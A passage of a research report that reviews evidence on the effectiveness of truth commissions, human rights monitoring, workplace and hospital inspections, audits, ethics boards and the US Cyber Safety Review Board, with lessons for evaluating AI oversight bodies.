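The studies also disagree because researchers counted different things as trials. Olsen and colleagues counted a trial only if it reached a verdict, but included trials of rebels and coup plotters. Kim and Sikkink counted indictments, arrests and detentions, but only of government agents accused of abuses. Their definition includes the proceedings against Augusto Pinochet and Slobodan Milošević, who both died before a verdict. Olsen and colleagues found trials in 81 countries, and Kim and Sikkink found them in 48. Only 36 countries were on both lists, about 39% of those on either list.

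Researchers also disagree about what counts as a truth commission. Olsen and colleagues counted 68, while Wiebelhaus-Brahm counted 28. Olsen's list includes a Uruguayan inquiry into the murder of two politicians and a Brazilian body that mainly processed victims' claims. Wiebelhaus-Brahm required a commission to make recommendations. Sikkink and Payne's joint project at first required a commission to produce a report, but dropped the rule because it excluded failures such as Serbia's commission. A list that includes only commissions that finished their work will make commissions look more successful than they are, and the same would be true of a list of incident boards that left out the ones that collapsed.

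The choice of countries changed the results too. Meernik and colleagues used Kim and Sikkink's definition of a trial and still found no effect. They included conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths, which gave them 82 countries that had been through civil war, compared with Kim and Sikkink's 16.

Olsen and colleagues compared scores at the transition with scores five and ten years later, regardless of when the trial or commission took place. The ten-year comparison would attribute all ten years of change to a commission that opened in the ninth year. A yearly comparison avoids this, but it can still miss reforms that take longer than the data cover.

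Some outcome scales also fit the theory badly. One early study found that Latin American countries with commissions scored higher on Polity, a measure of democracy. Brahm doubts that the commissions explain the higher scores, because Polity mainly records rules such as how a country chooses its leaders, and countries often settle those rules before a commission reports.

### When closer monitoring makes abuse look worse

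Human rights scores have the same reporting problem as AI incident counts, and it is especially serious for truth commissions. In CIRI, a country's torture score worsens from 1 to 0 once reported cases reach 50 in a year. Suppose police torture 200 people in a year and monitors hear of 40, so the country scores 1. A few years later, after a truth commission has encouraged victims to speak and local groups to keep records, police torture 120 people and monitors hear of 60. The country's score drops to 0 even though torture has fallen by 40%.

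In 2013 Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink argued that something like this had happened worldwide. The State Department and Amnesty reports had grown longer and more detailed over the decades, so coders were reading about abuses that earlier reports would have missed. Monitors had also begun to count more kinds of conduct as abuse. A flat or falling score could therefore hide a real improvement. David Richards, CIRI's co-creator, rejected the argument in 2016.

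Christopher Fariss proposed a statistical correction in 2014. He assumed that each country has a true but unseen level of respect for human rights in each year, and that every dataset is an imperfect reading of it. He divided the datasets into two groups:

- Records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. He assumed that these apply the same standard to every year.
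- Scores coded from annual reports, such as CIRI's. He let the standard behind these change from year to year.

If countries with the same record on mass killing receive lower torture scores in 2005 than in 1985, the gap is modeled as the result of stricter monitoring. The corrected scores show that respect for human rights has improved over recent decades, while the uncorrected scores show almost no change. The correction also reversed an earlier finding that countries that ratified the UN Convention against Torture had worse records.

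The correction depends heavily on the first group of data. In 2018 Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replaced the scores for torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers and still got Fariss's improving trend, so nearly all of the trend came from the decline in mass killing. When they gave every indicator similar influence on the result, the improvement disappeared. Fariss defended his approach in 2019. The disagreement is hard to settle from the scores alone, because his model would treat a government that replaced massacres with secret torture like one facing stricter monitors.

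A simpler remedy is to compare countries only with others in the same year, which corrects for any tightening of standards that affects them all equally. But it doesn't correct for the extra attention a commission brings to its own country. To do that, an evaluator needs a source that doesn't depend on how closely monitors are watching, such as a household survey that repeats the same questions.

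Closer monitoring after a commission would make human rights scores look worse, so it could explain some or all of the harm that Wiebelhaus-Brahm and Olsen and colleagues found. Wiebelhaus-Brahm estimated a larger effect where the commission's report was public, perhaps because publicity drew in monitors or because the report provoked the people it accused. If prosecutions also attract closer monitoring, the benefit that Dancy and colleagues found is probably an underestimate. In their main model, scores also fell by about 0.03 points for each year since the transition, other things being equal, which could reflect either tightening standards or a real decline.

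### How large would an effect have to be?

Even with perfect data, a few dozen commissions could have revealed only a very large average effect. Take the 91 transitions that Olsen and colleagues studied, and suppose that 28 of them had a commission, the number in Wiebelhaus-Brahm's models. Suppose also that the ten-year change in CIRI scores varies between countries with a standard deviation of 2 points. With the usual 5% test and 80% power, the smallest effect that a simple comparison would reliably detect is

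(1.96 + 0.84) × 2 × √(1/28 + 1/63) ≈ 1.3 points

That is nearly as much as a civil war takes away, and a temporary body without enforcement powers would be unlikely to do as much good. If countries varied only half as much, the figure would be about 0.6 points. With the original variation, detecting an effect of 0.3 points would take about 700 countries with commissions and 700 without, but the world has only about 200 countries.

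Yearly data let researchers compare each country with itself over time, which is partly why Dancy and colleagues could detect a small association for prosecutions. Their main model has 1,423 yearly observations, but these contain much less information than 1,423 separate cases would, because one year's record in a country closely resembles the next. Prosecutions also give researchers more to compare, since their number changes often within a country, while a commission usually happens once.

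Small samples also make the published results less trustworthy. If commissions really raised scores by 0.3 points, only about one in ten comparisons of this size would produce a statistically significant result. The significant estimates would all be at least 0.9 points in either direction, three or more times the size of the true effect, and about 4% of them would wrongly show harm.

An average can also hide the difference between good and bad commissions. In a guest post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Dancy suggested that commissions seem to have no general benefit because some, like Liberia's, are robust and others, like Sri Lanka's, exist mainly to impress foreigners. If half of the 28 commissions raised scores by one point and half did nothing, the average would be 0.5 points, too small to detect. Testing the 14 good ones separately wouldn't help, because with so few cases the smallest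 detectable effect rises to about 1.7 points. To learn why some commissions did better than others, researchers have had to look within countries, at victims, villages and what became of particular recommendations.

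## What did villages, victims and follow-up records show?

Researchers in Sierra Leone chose by lottery which groups of villages would receive a local equivalent of a truth commission. Countries cannot be assigned national commissions this way. The civil war of 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 people, and much of the violence was between neighbours. A national truth commission took over 7,000 statements but reached few people in the countryside. In 2007 a Sierra Leonean founded Fambul Tok ("family talk" in Krio) to fill that gap with local ceremonies.

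Fambul Tok works with "sections" of up to ten neighbouring villages. After months of preparation, people gather round a bonfire, where victims describe what happened to them, and perpetrators admit what they did and ask for forgiveness. Nobody prosecutes or pays participants. Afterwards Fambul Tok sets up a women's group, a "peace tree" where villagers can settle disputes and, in some places, a communal farm.

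### A lottery among villages

Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016), in *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital*, tested this programme. They describe their method in detail in a draft, *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?* (2015):

1. Fambul Tok identified sections in five districts that were willing to take part.
2. The researchers surveyed 100 of them and paired sections in the same district that had similar levels of wartime violence, conflict, economic activity and psychological health.
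3. They chose one section from each pair at random, so 50 sections held the ceremonies and 50 did not.
4. They interviewed about 12 people in each of two villages per section, 2,383 people in all.
5. They returned 9 and 31 months after the ceremonies in the first 40 sections, and about a year and a half after them in the other 60.

The researchers also registered their main measures before they had any results. This matters because a study of 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the programme does nothing.

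| Measure | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Forgiveness of those who did harm in the war | Higher |
| Trust in former fighters | Higher, by 9% in the draft |
| How often other villagers named someone as a friend or a source of help | 11% higher |
| Membership of parent-teacher associations | 25% higher |
| Trust in the community generally | No clear change |
| Income, crime and everyday disputes | No clear change |
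| Psychological wellbeing | 0.14 standard deviations lower |
| People with signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | About 11%, against 8% without the programme |

The programme raised forgiveness scores substantially, by 0.28 points. Before it began, victims who had lost a relative in the war scored 0.92 points lower than other victims, so the gain was about 30% of that gap.

J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports a 22% gain in trust in former fighters, so the size of this effect is uncertain. It also reports that the programme increased the prevalence of depression by 47% and of anxiety by 37%. In the draft, however, those percentages compare the programme's effects with those of a war injury. The harm to people's depression scores was 47% as large as the harm associated with having been maimed,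 which is serious but doesn't mean that 47% more people were depressed.

Only 40% of the people surveyed in the programme's villages had attended a ceremony. If all the extra PTSD was among those who attended, their rate rose by about 7 percentage points, nearly doubling. The true increase for attendees may be smaller, because people who stayed at home could also have heard the stories.

People may claim to have forgiven someone because that seems the right answer to give an interviewer. The researchers reduced this risk by working separately from Fambul Tok and asking months later. The friendship measure is also hard to inflate, since it depends on what other villagers said. The evidence that the effects lasted 31 months is weaker because it comes from only 40 sections, where the gains in social networks and public contributions were not statistically significant at either date.

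The trial shows that the same process can help people on one measure and harm them on another. An evaluator who had asked only about forgiveness would have wanted ceremonies everywhere, and one who had tested only for PTSD might have stopped them. An average of the two measures would depend mostly on the weight given to each. The trial tested a village programme a decade after a war, so it can't show what a national commission does.

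The result also contradicts the popular theory that talking about the past heals individuals, who then rebuild their relationships. In the trial, relationships improved while individuals' psychological health got worse. Anyone who had used psychological health as a surrogate for community ties would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Cilliers and colleagues suggest adding longer counselling, which might keep the benefits and reduce the harm, but they didn't test this in the trial.

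### What victims and communities say

In 2009 the political scientist David Mendeloff reviewed research on how trials and truth commissions affect victims emotionally and found little good evidence of much benefit or harm. *Accountability for Atrocities* (Peters and Esala, 2026), a brief for the Center for Victims of Torture, reviewed 103 studies of individuals and communities from 2010 to 2024. Sixty used interviews, focus groups or similar methods, and 32 used surveys. Only seven were survey experiments, so most of the studies can't separate the effect of a trial or commission from other causes.

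| Finding | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Most people in affected countries support proposals for justice | Representative surveys in Cambodia, Colombia, Sri Lanka and elsewhere, though support was only moderate in Spain and Burundi | Fairly strong, but only for proposals |
| Giving testimony can harm mental health | The Sierra Leone trial, and a national survey in Rwanda that found more depression and PTSD among witnesses | Strong for Sierra Leone, moderate for Rwanda, where people who testified may already have been worse off |
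| Trials, commissions and reparations change little in daily life | Fieldwork in Colombia, Sierra Leone, Uganda and elsewhere | Moderate, because many places agree but the studies lack comparison groups |
| Victims' support can fade | Repeated interviews with the same South African victims, who came to see amnesties as unfair | Moderate, from one study |
| Formal measures do little for reconciliation, or set it back | Studies in the Czech Republic, Cyprus, Uganda and Rwanda, with a contrary case in Bosnia | Weak to moderate |
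| Apologies, reburials, memorials and local ceremonies help | A few studies, including work in Cyprus, Zimbabwe and Mozambique | Promising but weak |

The last row needs particular caution. When researchers used a lottery to test Fambul Tok's programme, which is a local ceremony, they found psychological harm as well as benefits. Other local practices may seem gentler than court trials partly because fewer people have looked for their side effects.

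### Judging a commission by local expectations

Many Sierra Leoneans thought the purpose of transitional justice was to bring peace, which to them meant clinics, schools and roads. The national commission offered them a chance to testify, and some survivors called it a "provocation" because people told their stories and got nothing. Peters and Esala cite this research as a reason to ask whether a measure fits what people wanted.

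Local people know better than a foreign evaluator what would make their lives peaceful, and a commission they see as useless is unlikely to reconcile them. But a commission with no budget for schools can't fairly be marked down for failing to build them. An evaluator can report separately on whether the commission carried out its mandate well and whether the mandate suited the people it was for. The evaluator should ask people what they expect before the commission starts, because disappointment may change their memories of what they wanted.

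### What became of the recommendations

In 2011, Priscilla Hayner, a leading expert on truth commissions, wrote that no one had yet analysed how many of the commissions' thousands of recommendations governments had implemented, according to *Beyond Words*, from the Norwegian research institute CMI. *Are Truth Commissions Just Hot-Air Balloons?* (Langer, 2017) studied three countries through documents and 18 expert interviews. It gives no implementation rate, but its findings are bleak.

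- Kenya's commission made 91 recommendations in 2013. Parliament never discussed the report. The president apologised for past abuses in 2015 and promised a fund for victims, but he didn't link either to the commission, and the fund did not exist by late 2016.
- In Sierra Leone, the government left most recommendations alone. It did pass an anti-corruption law, usually without mentioning the commission.
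- Timor-Leste's commission made 204 recommendations, which parliament ignored. The country set up a follow-up office, but it interpreted its job so narrowly that it achieved little.

To separate the commission's influence from other causes, Langer looked for laws and decisions that referred to its report. This test can miss some of its influence, since a minister may borrow an idea without crediting it. But crediting the commission with every reform that matches its advice would overstate its influence. The Auschwitz Institute's *Truth Commissions and Their Contributions to Atrocity Prevention* (2020) says that Sierra Leone's commission contributed to wholesale reform of the army and police. Langer says that most of this reform happened before the commission finished. If he is right, the recommendations can't have caused most of it, though the hearings might have helped. The Auschwitz Institute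 notes that Timor-Leste's commission also recommended security reforms that were already under way.

The institute also compared 50 commissions with 54 cases of political or ethnic violence that no commission followed. It reports that the risk of genocide or political mass killing fell 46% more where there was a commission. However, its statistical table suggests that the 46% is a difference in average risk between the two groups, which could have existed from the start. Its results for democracy are much better when it counts only 34 "legitimate" commissions, which had to meet conditions such as publishing a final report. A government that allows publication is probably more democratic anyway, so this filter tends to select countries that were already likely to do well.

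### Counting 960 recommendations

The largest count so far comes from the Beyond Words project, led by Elin Skaar, Eric Wiebelhaus-Brahm and Jemima García-Godos, who published two books of results in 2022. Its database covers 960 recommendations from 13 Latin American truth commissions set up between 1983 and 2012 (Skaar, Rudling and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of truth commission recommendations*). Researchers recorded the characteristics of each recommendation, then used country studies and other sources to assess how far the state had implemented it.

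Governments had acted on most of the recommendations, whatever their type, though often only in part. About three-quarters of the recommendations were for stronger laws and institutions, and the rest mainly responded to the harm victims had suffered. The governments' record is better than earlier assessments had suggested. Time probably explains some of the contrast with Langer's cases, because Kenya's government had had only about three years to respond, while some Latin American governments had had more than three decades.

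The implementation rate depends on what counts as one recommendation. For part of its analysis, the project split recommendations that asked for several things, which produced 1,512 separate action items. Suppose a commission makes 100 recommendations with three parts each, and the government carries out one part of each. It has acted on 100% of the recommendations but completed 33% of the action items. An evaluator should publish both figures and report full and partial implementation separately.

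Making recommendations binding doesn't guarantee that a government will follow them. The parties to El Salvador's peace agreement had promised to carry out whatever its commission recommended. In March 1993, five days after the commission's report named officers responsible for killings, the legislature passed a broad amnesty.

### Colombia's running record

Beyond Words looked back, in some cases over decades, but monitoring in Colombia began almost as soon as the government and the FARC guerrillas signed their peace accord in 2016. The accord gave the Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies, at the University of Notre Dame, the job of tracking its implementation. The institute divided the text into 578 commitments and rates each one as not started, minimal (work has begun but is unlikely to finish on time at the current pace), intermediate (on course to finish on time) or complete.

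Three years after the signing, the institute rated about a quarter of the commitments complete and nearly a quarter not started. By late 2023, about a third were complete and roughly a tenth had not started. Disarmament went quickly and land reform slowly, and commitments on women and ethnic minorities lagged behind the rest. The institute had already tracked more than 30 other peace accords, so it could judge whether Colombia's pace was normal.

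This is a good model for early monitoring. Someone other than the signatories rates progress on the same scale every year, and the reports identify stalled commitments while the parties can still act on them. But the headline percentage gives a new committee the same weight as the redistribution of land. It also measures whether commitments were carried out rather than how peaceful the country is, so it doesn't reflect the murders of more than 400 former fighters since the accord.

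### Three routes of influence

A record of official action can miss much of a commission's effect. The political scientist Onur Bakiner argued in 2014 that commissions influence a country in several ways. A government may adopt the recommendations (direct political effect), campaigners may use the report to press a reluctant government, or judges and prosecutors may use the findings in court.

Argentina's commission influenced the government, the constitution and the courts at very different speeds. It recommended a human rights office within the government, which opened in 1984, the year of the report. Its advice that Argentina join international human rights treaties influenced the constitutional reform of 1994. Prosecutors used its evidence against the leaders of the military government in 1985, but laws passed in 1986 and 1987 halted most other cases. An evaluator who visited in 1990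 would reasonably have concluded that the courts would do little more with its evidence. When trials reopened in 2005, its findings helped bring perpetrators to justice.

In Timor-Leste, parliament ignored the report, but a few human rights groups kept using it. By 2020 a national centre named after the report was citing the report's recommendations to support human rights training for police and soldiers. Langer's verdict was fair when he wrote it, but this later use is a good reason to keep a record open to new evidence.

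### What carries over to AI bodies

The follow-up record is the easiest thing to copy. Each of the six companies in the White House Accord has five tasks due by the end of January 2027. An outside group could publish a table of these 30 items before the first deadline and rate them on the Kroc Institute's scale. The table should also show whether each auditor has tested any controls. For incident boards, the record should split compound recommendations and note which changes had begun before the board gave its advice.

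The Auschwitz Institute recommends planning and funding the follow-up body while the commission is still working, and keeping the two separate. A permanent AI board could track its own recommendations, as the NTSB does, but someone else should check its ratings.

The Sierra Leone trial is a reason to use several measures and to look for harm as well as benefit. Detailed public reports on AI incidents might help other developers fix the same security flaw, but they might also lead engineers to write less down. An evaluator could count those fixes and check whether companies' own incident reports become vaguer, and should announce both measures before the board's first report.

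AI oversight boards also have several audiences. Developers may want technical advice, a hacked company may want an explanation and compensation, and the public may expect the board to stop dangerous releases. A board without enforcement powers will disappoint anyone who expects it to stop releases, so it should find out early what people think it is for.

Other findings don't apply well to AI oversight bodies. Truth commissions deal with thousands of survivors, while the victims of the AI incidents reported in 2026 were mostly companies and public agencies. The rise in PTSD in Sierra Leone therefore has little bearing on hearings about a software breach. It would be more relevant to hearings about an AI system that had injured many people, or to audits of systems such as the one that scored 3.9 million children in Latin America.

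Truth commissions also tend to follow a change of regime, when the new government may gain by exposing the old one. AI developers stay in business and control their records while under examination by an oversight body. Kenya is the closer parallel because politicians with an interest in the findings were still in power. Langer reports that the president's office intervened over passages about the president's family before parliament shelved the report. Latin America's better record is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to how readily AI companies will take advice.

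Finally, a truth commission usually studies a period that has ended, so its findings about a massacre will still be true in 20 years, while an AI board's advice about a particular test environment may be obsolete within months. The board's follow-up record therefore needs a separate category for recommendations that became obsolete before companies acted on them. Otherwise, companies could improve their scores by waiting.

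## What is known about other inspection, audit and investigation bodies?

Inspectors and auditors, like AI oversight bodies but unlike truth commissions, deal with organisations that are still operating. Some inspect thousands of sites a year, which is enough for a real experiment. The most reliable evidence comes from workplace inspections and road audits. The evidence is thinnest for the US Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest precedent for an AI incident board.

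### Workplace safety inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal workplace safety rules. Between 1999 and 2014 it drew up yearly lists of workplaces with unusually high injury rates. If a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones to inspect. An inspector then arrived unannounced, walked through the site looking for hazards and discussed any violations with the managers. If there were violations, OSHA issued a citation and usually a fine a few weeks later.

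Three researchers used this lottery to study 13,251 workplaces on the lists from 2001 to 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, reports the analysis they had planned in advance. Over the year of the inspection and the next three years, workplaces that the lottery chose had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The researchers detected no change in sales, employment or business survival.

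The 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because the lottery didn't fully determine which workplaces were inspected. OSHA inspected about 80% of the chosen workplaces, but it also inspected 24% of the others within the next three years. Dividing 3% by that 56-point difference gives an effect of about 5% per inspection. The published paper, Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. This estimate is probably higher because it covers a longer period and corrects more fully for the late inspections. The paper also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted they would prevent the most.

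The same researchers had earlier found a similar effect in California, where the state agency Cal/OSHA chose workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces (95% interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%).

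This is weaker evidence than the federal trial, even though Cal/OSHA chose firms at random. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw but not selected, so they picked comparison firms from the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms, and skipped firms could have ended up in the comparison group. For these reasons, a review by the US Department of Labor rates the causal evidence as moderate.

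The California study measured injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs. Inspectors often find that these logs are incomplete and order the firm to keep better ones, so injuries can seem to rise after a visit. Levine (2012), in testimony to a House subcommittee, gave the example of very large manufacturing plants, whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Inspections don't change the incentives for recording compensation claims. An evaluator of an AI audit body could similarly count break-ins from victims' disclosures or insurance claims. The federal trial had to rely on employers' reports, so Johnson and colleagues concentrated on the most serious injuries, which employers are less likely to leave out.

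Another method gives a larger effect. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compares workplaces just above OSHA's cut-off for its priority list with similar workplaces just below it. Those above the cut-off were about 23 percentage points more likely to get a planned inspection. Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection reduced injuries that led to lost, restricted or transferred work by 1.6 per 100 full-time workers, or about 20%. The effect was less clear outside manufacturing and for a broader injury rate, and it was small and insignificant when they used only the 2007 data. They also note that most earlier studies had found little or no effect. An inspection therefore probably prevents between a few percent and a fifth of serious injuries at a dangerous workplace, and the lottery studies support the lower half of that range.

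These results carry over to AI only in part. OSHA enforces detailed rules about familiar hazards such as unguarded machines, while auditors of frontier models are still working out what to check. The lotteries also measure only the effect of one more inspection by an existing inspectorate, and leave out the effect of the threat of inspection on everyone else. Even a benefit of this size would be undetectable in AI incident counts. By the square-root formula, detecting a 9% cut in incidents would take about 1,850 incidents in the period before the board opened.

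### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, used a lottery to measure the effect of the threat of an audit. The study covered 608 villages in East and Central Java that were each about to build a road with public money, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. In some villages, officials learned before construction that government auditors would definitely check the project. In the others, the chance of an audit stayed at the usual 4%.

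Olken needed a measure of corruption that didn't depend on what officials or auditors reported, so engineers estimated the quantity and price of everything used in each finished road. He then compared the total with the village's reported spending. If a village reported spending 100 million rupiah on a road that the engineers valued at 75 million, a quarter of the money was missing.

*Monitoring Corruption* finds that guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from a little under 28%. This was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective. However, some of the corruption changed form, as officials in the audited villages gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives.

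Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job, by encouraging them to take part in the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average this had little effect, reducing missing wages but not missing materials. This may be because workers notice when they aren't paid, but no single villager gains much from measuring the gravel. Public scrutiny of AI developers could have the same weakness, since the people best placed to notice a problem may have little reason to look for it.

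The village officials knew that the auditors were coming and still stole less. A badly built road is hard to disguise before a visit because engineers can dig into it. An AI company, however, could close a test environment's open route to the internet the day before an announced audit and reopen it the day after. Activity logs that nobody can rewrite would make such changes harder to hide. But the engineers could also estimate what each road should have cost, and no one has an equally firm standard for a safe model.

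### Hospital inspections

Health care has a strong tradition of trials but has produced very few trials of inspection. *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016) included only studies with a comparison group or a series of measurements before and after inspection. Out of 3,941 records, two studies qualified, and neither was new since the previous edition in 2011. Cochrane, the research network behind the review, still presents this version on its website.

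One of the two studies covered 20 public hospitals in South Africa, 18 of which stayed to the end. An accreditation body helped half of them, chosen by lottery, to assess themselves against its standards and improve, then sent a different team to inspect them. Average compliance with the standards rose from 48% to 78% in these hospitals and stayed at 43% in the others. Only one hospital gained full accreditation during the study.

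A separate research team measured eight indicators of good care, such as patient satisfaction and the accuracy of medical records. The median gain of hospitals in the programme over the others was just 2.4 percentage points. Only nurses' own view of quality and teamwork differed by more than chance would easily explain.

The programme would have looked like a great success if judged only on compliance. The hospitals may have learned to satisfy the standards without improving care much, as critics of audit would predict. Timing is another possible explanation. The research team took its first measurements about seven months after the accreditors' first survey, so it missed any early gains, and it took its second only nine months after that. It also had to drop the measures closest to patients' health, including newborn deaths and infections after surgery, because the hospitals' figures weren't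 comparable.

The other study followed infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, at all 168 acute hospital trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England. Inspectors told a trust that they would visit within the next three months. If they found serious breaches of the hygiene code, they could issue a notice requiring the trust to fix them. Reported cases were already falling by about 108 a quarter before the inspections and fell by about 83 a quarter afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had only a year of data from before the inspections, and the health service was fighting infections in several other ways at the same time.

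Flodgren and colleagues rate the certainty of both results as very low. They add that inspections may take years to have an effect, and that their influence weakens with each step from the organisation to the patient. Neither study reported costs or side effects.

The South African programme is the most similar of these cases to external auditing under the White House Accord, because its accreditors could recommend changes but not enforce them. It is a reason to expect companies to score well on their auditors' checklists within a year or two, and to give those scores little weight until someone else has measured whether the controls work.

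### Monitors of police stations and prisons

Torturers hide what they do, so studies of torture prevention have the same trouble with counts as studies of AI incidents. In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley studied 16 countries over 30 years. They scored about 60 preventive measures in four groups, as OpenGlobalRights' *Torture prevention works but only with right ingredients* explains, and compared the scores with how much torture there was. The groups rank as follows:

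1. Detention safeguards, such as telling the family about an arrest and letting the detainee see a lawyer and a doctor, had the strongest association with less torture. They had to exist in practice, since a law that police ignored was not enough.
2. Prosecuting torturers and letting independent monitors visit places of detention also helped, but less.
3. Complaints bodies, such as ombudsmen, had no detectable preventive effect, though Carver and Handley write in International Law Observer that these bodies may still provide a remedy for individuals.

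The finding about complaints undermines a popular process measure. Carver and Handley (2020) point out in *Evaluating national preventive mechanisms* that the UN human rights office suggests tracking the share of torture complaints to which a government responds effectively. If complaints bodies don't reduce torture, a rise in that share doesn't show that torture has fallen. An AI oversight body that reported the share of public complaints it had resolved could mislead people in the same way.

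Carver and Handley rejected the existing torture indices because too many of the year-to-year changes were wrong. They built their own score for the frequency, geographical spread and severity of torture, and checked annual human rights reports against other documents and interviews. This should reduce the distortion that closer monitoring causes. But they scored preventive measures through similar research, and a researcher who knows that a country has reformed its police may interpret ambiguous evidence about torture in the country's favor. Having different people score torture and prevention, without seeing each other's work, would be an easy check.

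In *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, the physician Hans Draminsky Petersen objects to the ranking itself, arguing that preventive measures work together and that the study did not analyse how they interact. The Association for the Prevention of Torture, which commissioned the research, notes that many improvements in detention safeguards began as recommendations in monitors' reports. If monitors persuade a police force to let detainees see a lawyer on arrest, and torture falls as a result, an analysis that includes both measures will credit access to lawyers and understate the monitors' effect.

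This objection seems right, so monitors' third-place ranking, behind safeguards and prosecution, would be an unfair measure of their worth. Only two of the 16 countries had an operating "national preventive mechanism", the official monitoring body that a UN protocol requires, at any point in the period, so most of the results concern other monitors. A summary from the Asia Pacific Forum, a network of human rights institutions, lists unannounced visits among the most effective measures.

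The AI equivalent of a detention safeguard might be a default control, such as a closed network, that applies whenever a risky test begins. An auditor may do the most good by getting such controls adopted everywhere. The comparison is limited, though, because torture takes place in thousands of police stations under decades-old laws, and data from 16 countries can show only broad associations.

### Research ethics committees

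Research on ethics committees has not measured whether they achieve their main purpose. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts, and the board can demand changes or refuse. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) examined the research on how well these boards work. Grady later said that the review had found 45 studies from 20 to 30 years of research, and that none had tried to measure the boards' effectiveness, according to CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*.

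Research on institutional review boards has mostly covered delay, cost and inconsistency, and even on those the evidence is patchy. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards*, found a clear burden only where several local boards review the same multicentre study, and noted that the United States had no national system for gathering such evidence. A later survey, *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States*, still compares boards by how long they take to approve a study. Others have written questionnaires to rate a board's quality, and Abdirisak's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes an analysis of ten such questionnaires. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office was still calling for someone to examine whether the boards are effective, according to the title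 of a report included in Penn Medicine's reading list.

A research review board's speed is easier to measure than the harm it prevents. Every application has a date of arrival and a date of approval, but a prevented harm leaves no record. Almost every research institution also needs a board, so there is no comparison group. Speed doesn't show whether a board protects anyone, since a board could get the best score by approving every study within a day.

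Studies of inconsistency can show that some boards made mistakes, but not which ones. If ten boards review the same study and six approve it unchanged while four demand a safer dose, at least some of them are wrong. Researchers could learn more from a planted-fault test, which sends boards a realistic application containing a known danger. Independent experts could also compare plans from before and after review, without knowing which was which, and judge how much risk the board had removed.

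The same could happen to AI evaluation institutes. But few developers have to use them yet, so tested models can still be compared with untested ones.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board brought government officials and private experts together to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend changes. It started work in 2022 under an executive order on cybersecurity. Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon* lists its three completed inquiries, which covered Log4Shell (a flaw in widely used software), the hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 breach of Microsoft Exchange email accounts.

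Critics questioned the board's independence and powers. It belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, and a department official chaired it. Its outside members served part-time, and some worked for companies that competed with those under review, though members could withdraw from a case. The board couldn't subpoena evidence. The executive order had told it to begin with the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers broke into the networks of several federal agencies, but it examined Log4Shell instead. Critics saw this as a missed chance to investigate failures inside the government.

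The best evidence that the board influenced anyone comes from its Microsoft inquiry. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. Microsoft had published a theory about how the key leaked, and corrected it in March 2024 after the board repeatedly asked whether it would. This is strong evidence that the board changed what the public knew.

The board's effect on Microsoft's security is harder to establish. In its April 2024 report, the board called the company's security culture inadequate. In May Microsoft announced that it was building the board's recommendations into its security programme, and in June its president told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. But Microsoft had launched that programme in November 2023, and it had disclosed another serious hack, by a Russian group, in January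 2024. The board probably widened changes that had already begun, but this evidence doesn't show whether Microsoft's customers are now safer.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. In its memo, the department referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources", and Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against 'misuse of resources'* (2025) describes the dismissals as part of a drive to cut costs. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Dismissed members could apply to return, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that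 the board's future role was in question.

The dismissal is not evidence that the board had failed, because the memo treated every committee alike. But it ended any chance of judging those members' work over a longer period. One dismissed member told Axios, in *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), that the board had needed a few years to work out how to run investigations, and that the Salt Typhoon review was at an early stage. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to start almost from scratch. The removals had significantly affected the inquiry, according to a letter that the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025) published on 29 January.

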